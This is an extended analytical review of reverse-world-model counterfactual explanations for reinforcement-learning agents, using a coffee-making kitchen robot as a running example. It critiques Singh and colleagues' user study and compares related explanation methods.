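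An explanation uses both models. The owner names the counterfactual action $a_t^\diamond$, such as "pick up the milk". The forward model uses the robot's actual state and this action to predict the state that would have followed, $s_{t+1}^\diamond$. The reverse model takes that predicted state and the same action and generates an earlier state, $s_t^\diamond$. Its decoder turns that earlier state into an image, which the owner can compare with what the robot actually saw.

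This route goes one step forward and one step back with the same action, so it could return to where it started. The real fridge was empty, so an accurate forward model would predict that reaching for the milk leaves the gripper empty. From an empty gripper and an empty fridge, an accurate reverse model would then generate, as the previous state, the empty fridge that the owner has already seen.

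The route leads to a fridge with milk only if one of the models is biased towards the kitchen it was trained in. The forward model may predict a carton in the gripper because reaching for the milk always ended that way in training, or the reverse model may put milk on the shelf because the shelf was never empty in training. Both are plausible for Singh and colleagues' agents, each deliberately trained in a single unchanging environment where no object was ever moved, blocked or removed. For a robot trained in hundreds of kitchens, some of them without milk, the route might lead to an empty fridge.

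The obvious remedy is to skip the forward prediction and start from the outcome the owner wanted, a carton in the gripper. Singh and colleagues treat that outcome as implied by the user's action, but they don't explain how to turn it into an input for the reverse model. This seems easy for "pick up the milk". It is harder for "turn left", because the owner may want the robot to go all the way to the table, and running the model one step back from a left turn shows only the robot before it turned.

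In the Georgia Tech method, the reverse model starts from a predicted state, so any mistake in the forward prediction also carries over to the picture. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this when it combines forward and reverse models for training, because both start from the same real state and their errors build up separately.

The paper doesn't specify what the reverse model's summary contains at that point. During training, the summary usually covers many later images, but for a counterfactual action there is only the one predicted state and no recorded later images. One could first simulate a longer future and run the reverse model over it from the end, but Singh and colleagues don't describe doing this. They also don't specify whether the forward model passes on its latent state or a decoded image. An image seems more likely, because the two models learn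 their codes separately and the reverse model gets its codes from images.

The model represents a distribution, but the paper doesn't state whether the image shown is one random sample, the most probable state or the best of several. This hardly matters when the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. But if the milk had been on each shelf equally often and the robot had reached for it equally readily, a single image would leave out one of two equally probable states. Showing several samples would help in that case, as it does with forward rollouts.

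Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and the forward model have been trained. They also see an advantage in the shared data, because a system that didn't train with the agent could hardly reproduce what the agent expects. For counterfactuals far from the agent's routine, they suggest strategies that make the agent explore more during training. More exploration would add data for states where d(s) is close to zero. π in the formula would then describe the exploring behaviour as well as the agent's own, so the pictures could cover more kitchens but show less about this robot.

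The paper doesn't report a separate measure of how accurately the reverse model reconstructs earlier states, which would be easy to calculate from recordings the model hadn't seen. It also doesn't report running the policy on the generated fridge to check whether the robot does pick up the milk.

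## Would the agent have acted differently in the state it is shown?

The owner now has a picture of a fridge with milk in it. Singh and colleagues describe such a picture as a state in which the agent would have chosen the action the user wanted. Whether it would have depends on the policy, but the reverse model generates the picture without using the policy. It learns only to reproduce the image that came before, regardless of which action the policy would choose in that state.

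One can test the claim by feeding the generated state to the policy and seeing which action comes out. This is a *policy check*.

### What a counterfactual state needs

A counterfactual state is *valid* if the policy chooses the counterfactual action there. For a policy that specifies a single action, this means π(s) = a◇. If the policy gives each action a probability, validity needs a further criterion, such as requiring the action to be the most probable one. Gajcin and Dusparic add that in reinforcement learning the desired behaviour may be a whole plan. A robot that picks up the milk and then puts it back would pass a check on one action without making the coffee its owner wanted.

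The state should also be close to the real one. *STACHE* (2025) combines closeness and validity by defining a minimal counterfactual state as the nearest state in which the policy chooses a different action. When the user has named the action, the definition becomes

$$s_t^\diamond \in \arg\min_{s:\ \pi(s)=a_t^\diamond} \mathrm{dist}(s, s_t)$$

where dist measures how much two states differ.

A counterfactual can be close and valid but still useless. *CF-OPT* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Changing a few pixels in an image of an empty shelf might make the robot reach out, but the shelf would still look empty to the owner.

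So the state has to be plausible too, although *CF-OPT* notes that researchers have not agreed on what this means. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) considers a generated example plausible if it is about as far from the nearest real example of its class as that real example is from others in the class. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* instead uses rules for a simulated bike-sharing system. For example, a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The rules held for 82% of the states that one neural-network method generated. A similar rule for the kitchen might be that one carton can't be in two places.

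Finally, somebody must be able to reach the state. Gajcin and Dusparic show a chess position that closely resembles the real one and is meant to make the requested move the best, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it. In a kitchen, whether a state can be reached depends on who is acting. The robot may have no action for moving milk between shelves, while the owner can do it in seconds.

A reverse model is best suited to producing plausible states, because it generates scenes like those in its training recordings. Its training doesn't reward closeness to the real state, and favours valid states only to the extent that the recordings do.

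### A likely past in which the robot did something else

Suppose another household keeps its milk on the bottom shelf of the fridge on 95% of mornings and on the top shelf on the other 5%. Reaching down is slow, so when the milk is on the bottom shelf, the robot picks up the carton only 10% of the time and usually fetches powdered milk from the cupboard instead. When the milk is on the top shelf, it picks up the carton 90% of the time. Picking up the milk from either shelf leaves a carton in the gripper and an empty fridge.

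One morning the milk is on the bottom shelf, and the robot goes to the cupboard. The owner asks why it didn't pick up the carton. A good answer would show the carton on the top shelf, but Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for an exact reverse model:

| Where the milk was | P | π | d | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom shelf | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.68 |
| Top shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.32 |

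About two times in three, the owner would see the milk on the bottom shelf, where it was when the robot went to the cupboard. The robot is nine times as likely to pick up the milk when it is on the top shelf, but the milk is on the bottom shelf nineteen times as often. These numbers are invented, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

If we draw one state from this distribution and run the policy there, the robot picks up the milk with probability 0.68 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.9, or about 0.36, compared with 0.14 on an average morning. The reverse model therefore overrepresents states in which the action is likely, but most of its pictures would still mislead the owner.

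Singh and colleagues' claim would be exactly right if the agent always took the same action in the same state and all the recordings came from its final policy. π would then be either 0 or 1, and every state in which the policy chooses another action would drop out of the Bayes formula. DreamerV3 meets neither condition, because it samples its actions and its replay buffer also contains experience from earlier versions of the policy.

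Filtering the data might help. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) trained a different kind of image generator to explain agents that play Atari games, and left out every step where the agent had acted at random. For a reverse model, one could keep only the steps where the recorded action is the one the current policy is most likely to choose. In the example, this would remove every pick-up from the bottom shelf, so the model would learn to show the top shelf. But it would also leave gaps in the recorded sequences, and the data would need filtering again whenever the policy changed.

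### One step forward and one step back

The forward prediction causes a separate problem, which the empty fridge has already illustrated. If only one earlier state could have led to the predicted outcome and both models are exact, the reverse model must return the real state:

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{forward},\ a_t^\diamond\ }\; s_{t+1}^\diamond \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reverse},\ a_t^\diamond\ }\; s_t$$

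The owner would get back the scene they asked about, in which the robot has already chosen a different action. This follows from the definitions, though Singh and colleagues do not discuss it. If the generated picture differs from the real one, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

Several earlier states may be possible. In the household with two shelves, the reverse model returns the real scene 68% of the time and shows the top shelf the rest of the time. The difference is useful here because the robot would have behaved differently.

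The agent may also see only part of its surroundings. Singh and colleagues' agents see a window of 7 × 4 squares in a 15 × 15 kitchen world. When such an agent steps to the right, the leftmost column disappears from view. To undo the step, the reverse model has to fill in that column, probably with whatever stood there during training. If somebody has since removed a stove from that column, the picture may show a stove that was not in the real image. This would help the owner, but only because the stove's old place happened to be at the edge of the window.

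The models may instead be inexact and fall back on scenes from their training, as when they show milk in a fridge that is empty. This probably did little harm in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because each agent was trained in only one kitchen, where the policy most likely also took the right action. For an agent trained in many kitchens, the models could fall back on a typical scene in which it doesn't take that action, as with the robot that usually finds its milk on the bottom shelf.

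Other researchers use the round trip to improve their models. *Cycle-World* (2026) describes a method for generating long videos in which a reverse model predicts the context the forward model started from, and the method uses any mismatch to correct the forward model. This makes sense for video, but two models that passed the test perfectly would show the owner nothing new.

*DiffUNet^2* (2026), which concerns scientific data that change over space and time, allows for several possible pasts. Its training runs each generated past forward and requires only that it lead to the right later state. A past with the carton on either shelf would pass that test, because the robot can pick up the carton from both. The test checks whether the action would work, so one still has to run the policy to see whether the robot would choose it.

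### What the shared training data can support

Singh and colleagues point out that the reverse model learns from the agent's own data. This is a good reason to think that the pictures resemble what the agent has usually seen, but a weaker reason to think that the agent would act as the user wanted. For example, the robot in the second household still goes to the cupboard even though it has good reason to expect milk on the bottom shelf.

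The reverse model and the policy are also separate networks with different training goals. The reverse model has to reproduce the whole image, including details that don't affect the reward. If the milk cartons in training were always red, it will probably draw a red carton even if the policy ignores colour. An owner with a blue carton might then buy a red one unnecessarily.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that both world models must predict well in parts of the environment that the agent rarely visits. They add, citing Jonathan Balloch's 2024 doctoral dissertation, that world models in reinforcement learning are prone to forgetting aspects of the environment that aren't directly relevant to the policy. This could be a serious problem for counterfactuals, because users often ask about actions that the agent has stopped taking. For example, the coffee robot may have opened every cupboard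 early in training and later learned to ignore all but one. If the forward model has forgotten what is in the others, it will give the reverse model a wrong outcome to start from.

Gaps in the training data also make the policy check less reliable. A policy network outputs an action for any image, even one unlike any it was trained on. If the robot reaches for a grey smear that may or may not be a carton, we learn little about how it would behave in a real kitchen. The check is therefore not very informative unless the generated state is plausible.

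### Running the policy check

Singh and colleagues' paper does not report a policy check, although one would take little compute. The main complication is that DreamerV3's actor takes as input a latent state that depends on the robot's history as well as the current image. One solution is to process the recorded images up to the moment before the choice, then give the encoder the generated image in place of the real one. This comes close to what the owner asked, because it tests what the robot would have done if everything that morning had been the same until it saw this fridge.

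Huber and colleagues faced a similar problem with their Atari agents, which take four consecutive frames as input. Their generator produces only one, so they copied it four times. A moving ghost in Pacman would then look stationary to the agent.

They ran the check on two methods, using three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents. Their own method produced the requested action in 46–70% of cases, depending on the agent. An earlier method, Counterfactual State Explanations, produced it in 17–28%. The agents had five or six actions, so a random choice would match the request 17–20% of the time. Unlike these two methods, the reverse world model was not designed to change the agent's action, so it would be unwise to assume that its pictures pass the check.

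A policy check could also help choose which picture to show:

1. Draw many earlier states from the reverse model.
2. Discard any that break the rules of the environment.
3. Run the policy in each remaining state and keep those in which it chooses the counterfactual action.
4. Show the owner the one closest to the real state.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) filters candidates in much the same way, but finds them by searching through the environment rather than using a reverse model. In the example with the two shelves, ten samples would include the top shelf about 98% of the time. Rarer states need far more samples. If only 1% of the generated states are valid, even 100 samples would contain no valid states about 37% of the time.

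Sometimes no state will pass the check. For the robot at the empty fridge, exact models would keep returning the empty fridge, and the check would reject it every time unless the reverse model started from the outcome the owner wanted. Finding no state can also be the right result. In one of Gajcin and Dusparic's test games, their method found no state for 123 of 500 requests, and in 80 of those cases a well-trained agent would never have chosen the requested action. It seems better to tell the owner that no state was found than to show a picture that failed the check.

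Which state is closest depends on how one measures distance. In a kitchen made of square tiles, one can count the tiles that differ, so removing an object changes one tile and moving it changes two. For camera images, comparing pixels would give too much weight to the lighting. There is some evidence for showing the closest state. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, although the task was abstract.

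But the closest valid state can be fragile. *STACHE* describes such states as tipping points, where a small change can alter the policy's choice. Suppose the robot would pick up the milk with probability 0.51 if the carton stood at the front of the bottom shelf, and 0.9 if it stood on the top shelf. The front of the bottom shelf is closer to the real scene, but if the owner put the milk there, the robot would still not pick it up about half the time. With a stricter threshold in the policy check, such as 0.8, the explanation would show the milk on the top shelf instead.

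A simulator allows a more direct test than feeding an image to the policy. Singh and colleagues' kitchen is made of tiles, so somebody could rebuild the generated scene in it, leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged, and let the agent continue. This would show whether the agent picks up the milk and whether it then makes the coffee.

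## What happened when people were given reverse-model explanations?

A generated picture might help someone identify what went wrong even if it would fail a policy check. Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Everyone watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee and tried to identify the cause. The 37 people who saw pictures from the reverse world model were right in 65% of cases, and the 33 who didn't were right in 27%.

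The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear why the pictures helped, because they showed both what the agent expected and how the kitchen had looked before the researchers changed it.

### A recipe with lava

The researchers built the kitchen in Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. The agent gathers nearby ingredients, then uses appliances to complete a recipe. The recipes are deliberately strange, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real coffee. Coffee may need lava or milk straight from a cow, and one recipe uses a stove where another uses a microwave.

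Singh and colleagues trained four agents, each in a kitchen whose layout never changed. They wanted the agents to be *overfitted*, meaning so closely fitted to one layout that a small change would make them fail. Adaptable agents would have produced few failures to explain. The researchers argue that people will need explanations of failures anyway, because no agent is perfect in a complex real environment.

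After training, the researchers changed one thing in each kitchen and recorded what the agent did. In one kitchen they removed an object that the recipe didn't need. In the others they moved, obstructed or removed one that it did need. Removing an unneeded object could still change the agent's behavior, because an overfitted network may depend on anything that was always in view during training, including things the agent never uses.

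### What the participants saw

Both groups watched a video of each failed run and saw four snapshots from it. One snapshot showed the moment the agent left the best route, and the researchers picked the other three at random. In the explanation group, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the right action.

Participants then completed a sentence about the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Participants also had to describe their reasoning in a text box, to discourage careless clicking. Singh and colleagues did not analyse these descriptions, which might reveal how people used the pictures.

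Participants saw the four scenarios in random order, and the median session took 21 minutes. They were 19 to 73 years old, with an average age of 41. They earned $12 an hour, and all of them received a 50-cent bonus offered for good answers.

The researchers knew where the run had gone wrong and chose which moments to explain. Participants didn't ask the robot any questions. A real owner would have to find where the run went wrong in the video and name the action the robot should have taken. Both groups saw the same moments, so the choice doesn't bias the comparison, but people would probably do worse if they had to find the moments themselves.

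It is also unclear what a counterfactual action means for the three random snapshots. The agent may already have been acting correctly at those moments. A generated picture could then show how the scene normally looked, but not what would have made the agent behave differently.

### How often they found the cause

| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Odds ratio | p-value |
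|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 10 of 37 (27.03%) | 1 of 33 (3.03%) | 11.85 | 0.00571 |
| Moved an essential object | 32 of 37 (86.49%) | 11 of 33 (33.33%) | 12.80 | 0.00001 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 23 of 37 (62.16%) | 9 of 33 (27.27%) | 4.38 | 0.00337 |
| Removed an essential object | 31 of 37 (83.78%) | 14 of 33 (42.42%) | 7.01 | 0.00034 |
| All four together | 96 of 148 (64.86%) | 35 of 132 (26.52%) | 5.12 | < 0.00001 |

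On average, people with pictures solved 2.6 of the four scenarios and people without them solved 1.1.

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts possibilities directly instead of relying on an approximation. When the missing object was non-essential, 10 of the 37 people with pictures were right, and only 1 of the 33 without. Suppose the pictures made no difference, so that these 11 people would have been right in either group. Random assignment alone would then have determined how many of the 11 received pictures, as if somebody had drawn 11 names from a hat with 37 red slips and 33 blue ones. The probability of drawing exactly $k$ red slips is

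$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{37}{k}\binom{33}{11-k}}{\binom{70}{11}}$$

where $\binom{37}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ people from 37. For $k$ = 10 this gives 0.0053, and for $k$ = 11 it gives 0.0004. The sum is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the pictures as the real one, about 0.0057.

This matches the value in the table, so the test was one-sided, meaning it counted only results in favour of the pictures. The values for the other scenarios are also consistent with one-sided tests. If we also count equally unlikely results in the opposite direction, the p-value for this scenario rises to about 0.0074. It would still be below 0.05 after multiplying by four to allow for the four scenarios.

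The odds ratio measures the size of the difference. In the explanation group, 10 people were right and 27 were wrong, so the odds of being right were 10/27, or about 0.37. In the other group they were 1/32, or about 0.031. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10/27}{1/32} = \frac{10 \times 32}{27 \times 1} \approx 11.85$$

People with pictures were about nine times as likely to be right (27.03% versus 3.03%); the figure of 12 is the ratio of their odds. This odds ratio is very uncertain because the group without pictures gave only one correct answer. With two, it would have been 5.7. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 99.

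The scenario with the moved object has a similar odds ratio, 12.80, but the pictures raised the proportion of correct answers there by 53 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the missing non-essential object. The percentage points are more useful to a developer deciding whether the pictures are worth showing.

### Four answers from each person

The bottom row of the table pools 280 answers, 148 from people with pictures and 132 from people without. Fisher's test assumes the answers are independent, but each person gave four of them. One person's answers tend to be correlated, because someone who studies the snapshots carefully will tend to do well in several scenarios. The pooled answers therefore contain less information than answers from 280 different people would, and the pooled p-value is too small.

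In the worst case, each person's four answers would be all right or all wrong, and the study would contain only 70 independent answers. The same percentages would correspond to roughly 24 of 37 people correct in one group and 9 of 33 in the other. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.002, so the overall result doesn't depend on the mistake. The tests for the separate scenarios don't have this problem, because each person appears only once in each.

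The study also used only four kitchens, one for each kind of change. The tests suggest that other people would benefit from these pictures in these kitchens. They can't show that the pictures would work as well in another kitchen, or that moved objects are generally easier to identify than obstructed ones.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such details can matter. The researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals and asked 100 participants to identify the goal from an explanation. With the best explanation method, participants were right 69.3% of the time for one goal and 40.5% for another. Testing several kitchens for each kind of change would help separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of a particular layout.

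### Satisfaction, trust and workload

After the four scenarios, participants filled in three questionnaires. The first had seven questions about their satisfaction with the "error reports", which consisted of the videos and snapshots and, for the explanation group, the generated pictures. The second had eight questions about trust. The third was the NASA Task Load Index, which has six questions about how demanding a task was, including the effort and frustration involved.

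| Measure | Better in the group with pictures? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | yes, higher | 0.0036 |
| Trust | yes, higher | 0.034 |
| Workload | yes, lower | 0.0001 |

The paper's text reports p-values but no average scores, so readers have to judge the size of the differences from plots.

Singh and colleagues tested four hypotheses, about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and workload. Testing several hypotheses increases the chance that one will look significant by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, and the trust result is not significant at the new threshold of 0.0125.

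Holm's correction, which is less strict, starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The other three results pass, so the threshold for trust is 0.05 and its p-value of 0.034 is significant. But if the trust test was one-sided, like the accuracy tests, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.07 and the result would fail under either correction. The evidence for higher trust is therefore weak.

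It is also unclear what the participants trusted. The hypothesis was about trust in the agent, but one question asked whether they were wary of "the tool", which could also mean the error report. It would be reasonable to trust a report that had helped them find four faults, but higher trust in a robot that had just failed four times would be concerning.

To find out whether the trust is justified, researchers would need to show people both reliable and unreliable agents. A good explanation should raise trust in the reliable agents and lower it in the unreliable ones. Every agent in this study failed, so even a convincing increase in trust couldn't show that people had become better at judging when to rely on an agent.

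The satisfaction result is stronger, but satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group received real explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received *placebic* explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained nothing new, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The last group received no explanations.

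In the test that followed, people who had received real explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group. Yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. People who made smaller errors also gave better ratings to the practice session and to the explanations' usefulness. Similarly, people in the coffee study may have liked the reports because they could solve the scenarios. Solving them could also account for part of the lower workload, since the NASA questionnaire includes a question about how well people think they did.

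Towers and colleagues found an even weaker link between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how well they could identify the agent's goal from it. Participants rated their understanding of two kinds of explanation almost equally, at an average of 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. They identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the first kind, but only 28.7% of the time with the second. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

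Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure what users think of an explanation but not how well it works for a given problem. They call for tests based on what people can do, to complement ratings. The coffee study meets this standard because its main result comes from questions with right answers. Only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to a survey by Milani and colleagues that Towers and colleagues cite.

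### The extra pictures took no extra time

People who were shown the pictures took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, including watching the video and describing their reasoning, compared with 3.68 minutes for people who weren't. The difference is not significant (p = 0.35), which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the pictures don't add to the time people need.

This seems likely, though the test was again one-sided and could detect only whether people with pictures were faster. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference, treating the 280 times as independent, runs from 48 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower with pictures. People with pictures were slower on average only in the hardest scenario, where they took 4.37 minutes to look for the non-essential object, compared with 3.80 minutes for the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but people may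 have looked longer because the pictures showed them that there was something to find.

### A picture of the kitchen before the change

Participants without generated pictures saw only the altered kitchens, so if a cow stood behind the microwave, they could not tell whether it had always been there. Participants with generated pictures could compare the altered kitchen with a close likeness of the original. The reverse model had learned from a kitchen that never changed, so it would tend to draw that kitchen whatever action it received.

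The generated pictures may therefore have let people find the changes by comparing images, without thinking about what the agent expected. For example, a person could notice that the cow had moved and choose "cow" and "moved". The group without generated pictures may have been at a particular disadvantage with the two removed objects. The paper states that every object on the list appears in at least one snapshot, but a removed object can't appear in a picture of the kitchen it is missing from. Unless there was a second object of the same kind, or the researchers removed the object partway through the run, this group never saw it.

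However, people seem to have done more than compare pictures. Among those given pictures, 84% identified the missing object when the recipe needed it, but only 27% did when the recipe didn't. If they had only compared pictures, the two objects should have been about equally easy to find. They may have used the recipe to decide where to look, then checked the picture. The non-essential object may also have been harder to see, or one of the wrong answers in that scenario may have been unusually tempting. We can't tell, because there was only one kitchen of each kind.

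A different control group would help. Each of the following could replace the generated pictures beside the snapshots:

| Picture in the control group | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| The altered scene, redrawn by the model's decoder | Whether any extra picture helps |
| A screenshot of the original kitchen from the same position | Whether the reverse model adds anything to a "before" picture |
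| The forward model's prediction of the next state | Whether it helps to run a model backwards |

The redrawn scene would be a placebo, because it would look like an explanation but add no information. The study by Shymanski and colleagues shows that the choice of control group can change a conclusion. Their real explanations led to significantly smaller errors than placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but not than no explanation (p = 0.073). Participants also earned bonuses for accuracy, and these were higher with real explanations than with either control. In the coffee study, a placebo would probably do little to improve accuracy, since a second picture of the altered kitchen doesn't show what used to be there. A placebo group would be more useful for interpreting the satisfaction and trust scores.

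The screenshot matters most because, if people did equally well with a screenshot of the original kitchen, a developer could skip the reverse model and look up a matching image in the replay buffer. The generated pictures would still be useful to an owner who had never seen the training kitchen and had no record of it. In these experiments a close match should usually exist, because each agent saw the same layout throughout training. An agent trained in hundreds of kitchens might have no recorded image that fits the present scene, in which case a model that can generate one would have a clearer advantage. Singh and colleagues couldn't test this with their overfitted agents.

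In the study by Towers and colleagues, people answered most accurately (53.0% correct) when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. This method needs stored experience and a way to find similar situations, but no model that generates images. With saliency maps, people answered 22.5% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The task was different from the coffee kitchen, so these percentages don't predict results there, but they make training recordings a serious alternative to the reverse model.

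### Backwards or forwards

The study shows only that pictures from the reverse model were better than no generated pictures. It can't show that a reverse model explains failures better than a forward one, because no participant saw a forward prediction.

A forward prediction might have helped participants just as much in these kitchens. The forward model learned from the same unchanging layout, so if the researchers had moved the cow, the model's predicted next image might well have shown it in the old place, and participants could have spotted the difference. The reverse model should have a clearer advantage when the action uses up or picks up an object, because the object is then visible before the action and gone afterwards.

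We also can't compare the result with those of other studies. For example, Alabdulkarim and colleagues' experiential explanations led to a higher success rate, but their participants chose between two directions instead of 16 combinations, and more than half succeeded without an explanation.

Towers and colleagues showed every participant all four methods in random order, rather than directly comparing groups that saw different kinds of explanation in the same kitchens. Their design needs fewer people but leaves time for only a few questions on each method. They asked four per method and later thought this was too few.

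### Understanding the kitchen or the agent

Singh and colleagues conclude that their explanations significantly increase people's understanding of the agent's policy. However, the correct answers described the kitchen rather than the policy. For example, "the cow has moved" is correct because the researchers moved the cow, regardless of what the policy would have done in the scene shown. The missing policy check therefore doesn't affect the accuracy scores, but the scores can't replace that check.

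Knowing the cause of a failure is only part of understanding an agent. A fuller test would ask people to predict what the agent would do in a kitchen they haven't seen, as Madumal and colleagues did with clips of StarCraft II. For example, it could ask whether the robot would still find the cow if the cow stood one square to the left of its usual place. Two people who scored full marks in the coffee study could answer differently. Someone who learned only that the cow moved might say yes, while someone who understood that the agent depends on a fixed layout might be less sure.

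### Has anybody repeated the study?

Singh and colleagues posted their paper on 12 May 2025, presented it on 17 August at the IJCAI 2025 workshop on explainable AI (XAI), and revised it on 18 August. IJCAI is a large AI conference. The workshop's reviewers peer-reviewed the paper, with neither reviewers nor authors knowing the other's identity. The workshop kept no archival proceedings, so that authors could still submit their work elsewhere.

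The result comes from one study by the people who invented the method. No journal version, full conference version or replication by another group seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Letting people move the cow

Singh and colleagues' hypothesis that reverse-model explanations help people control an agent remains untested, because nobody in the study tried to use one to change an agent's behavior, for example by putting the cow back to see whether the robot would make coffee.

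The study did not directly test whether the explanations are actionable, but such a test would be fairly easy to add in a grid world. Participants could rearrange the kitchen with a mouse and let the agent try again, and the researchers could count how often it finished the recipe. A control group could do the same without seeing the generated pictures.

Putting everything back would probably work for these agents, because they had learned to make coffee in exactly that kitchen. A harder version of the task could prevent this by fixing the cow to its new square and letting people move only the other objects. People could then no longer copy the old layout shown in the generated picture. They would have to work out which features of the old kitchen the robot needs, such as a clear path to the cow, and find another way to provide them. This version would need agents trained in more than one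 kitchen, because an overfitted agent might fail whatever people tried.

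## How do other methods find a state that changes the agent's action?

A reverse world model generates a picture of what usually came before an outcome, and the agent's choice of action affects that picture only through the training data. Other methods start from the agent's choice. Two redraw the agent's current image as a scene in which it would act differently, and a third searches a simulator for such a scene. Researchers have tested all three on people. In one study, people learned more about the agents from explanations they seem to have liked less.

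The coffee robot at the empty fridge is a useful test case for all of these methods, with "pick up the milk" as the counterfactual action.

### Redrawing the agent's image

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) explains agents that play Atari games. The method needs access to the inside of the policy network, which it splits in two. The first part, A, turns an image into a code of 256 numbers, and the second turns that code into a probability for each action.

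They then train a generator to redraw the game image from the agent's action probabilities and a short description of everything in the image that doesn't affect the agent's action. An encoder produces this description. They train it against a second network that predicts the action probabilities from the description, so the encoder learns to leave out whatever makes those predictions accurate. The generator then has to use the action probabilities to draw what was left out. Without the second network, the generator ignored the probabilities. For the coffee robot, the description would cover the fridge and the walls, and the generator would add a carton when the probability of "pick up the milk" was high.

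Simply setting that probability to 100% could produce an unrealistic image, so the method looks for a code close to the real one that makes the action more likely:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\ \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s))\rVert^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),\,a^\diamond)\big)$$

Here $E_w$ compresses the agent's code into a form that is safer to alter, and $D_w$ converts it back. The first term keeps the new code near the real one. The second term falls as the counterfactual action becomes more likely, from about −0.1 at a probability of 10% to −2.3 at 90%. The generator then produces the image from the resulting action probabilities.

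The method runs part of the policy on the altered code during the search, but it never runs the policy on the finished picture. The generator's training doesn't penalise a picture in which the agent would still take its old action. Huber and colleagues give this as one reason so few of the pictures passed their policy check. Olson and colleagues had argued against judging pictures by the probability of the requested action, because it can also be high for obvious fakes and for changes too small to see. That is a good reason to add other tests, but the policy check is still needed.

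In the fridge example, this method has an advantage over the reverse model because it starts from the real image and needs no predicted outcome, so it avoids the round trip that can lead back to the same empty shelf. The owner would probably see the same fridge with a carton in it. But the generator has trouble with small objects. Shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappeared, although the researchers had adjusted the training to preserve them. In another game, the generator drew the player's submarine in two places at once, which never happened in the training images. The equivalent in the kitchen would be the same carton drawn on both the table and the shelf.

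### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues first tested whether their generated counterfactual images looked real. Thirty people who weren't machine-learning experts played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real game images averaged 4.97, counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real images and counterfactuals was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but a gap of almost one point is hard to dismiss.

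In the second study, 60 participants had to find out which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The researchers had covered the part of the screen that showed the faulty agent's own ship, then trained that agent until it scored about as well as the normal one. After playing the game and watching a video of each agent, participants said which one they thought was faulty and which object it couldn't see.

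Participants then looked at 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to. Every explanation showed the original image, the changed image and a version with the differences highlighted. After seeing a chart of their own ticks, they answered the first two questions again.

Half of the participants saw generated pictures, and the other half saw the nearest match among 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had taken a different action. This is much like looking up an image in the replay buffer instead of using a reverse model, which takes more computation.

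| Changed image | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | "Can't tell", before and after | Named the hidden object after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 3, then 1 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest recorded frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2, then 7 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody in either group named the hidden object from the videos alone. Guessing would have produced about seven correct answers among 60 people, so the videos may have misled participants. One participant suspected that the agent couldn't see the barriers, because the side facing the ship was more damaged.

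Both groups had the same extra time and the same chart, so practice can't explain why only one of them improved. The recorded frames were real but often very different from the original image, with many aliens added or removed. Some also showed the faulty agent's ship in a different position, which hid the flaw. A lookup would probably work better in the unchanging kitchens of the coffee study.

According to one passage in the paper, the recorded frames also made participants significantly more successful (p = 0.0009), but this contradicts the counts. The p-value matches a test of whether the distribution of answers changed at all, and most of that change came from more people choosing "can't tell".

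The faulty agent also suited the method unusually well. The ship stayed in place in every picture generated for that agent, so participants only had to notice which object never moved. The coffee robot's owner has a harder task, because knowing that the robot pays attention to milk doesn't tell them where the robot expects to find it. The owner would also want to choose which moment and counterfactual action to ask about. In the study, a program chose both, because many of the possible actions hardly changed the image.

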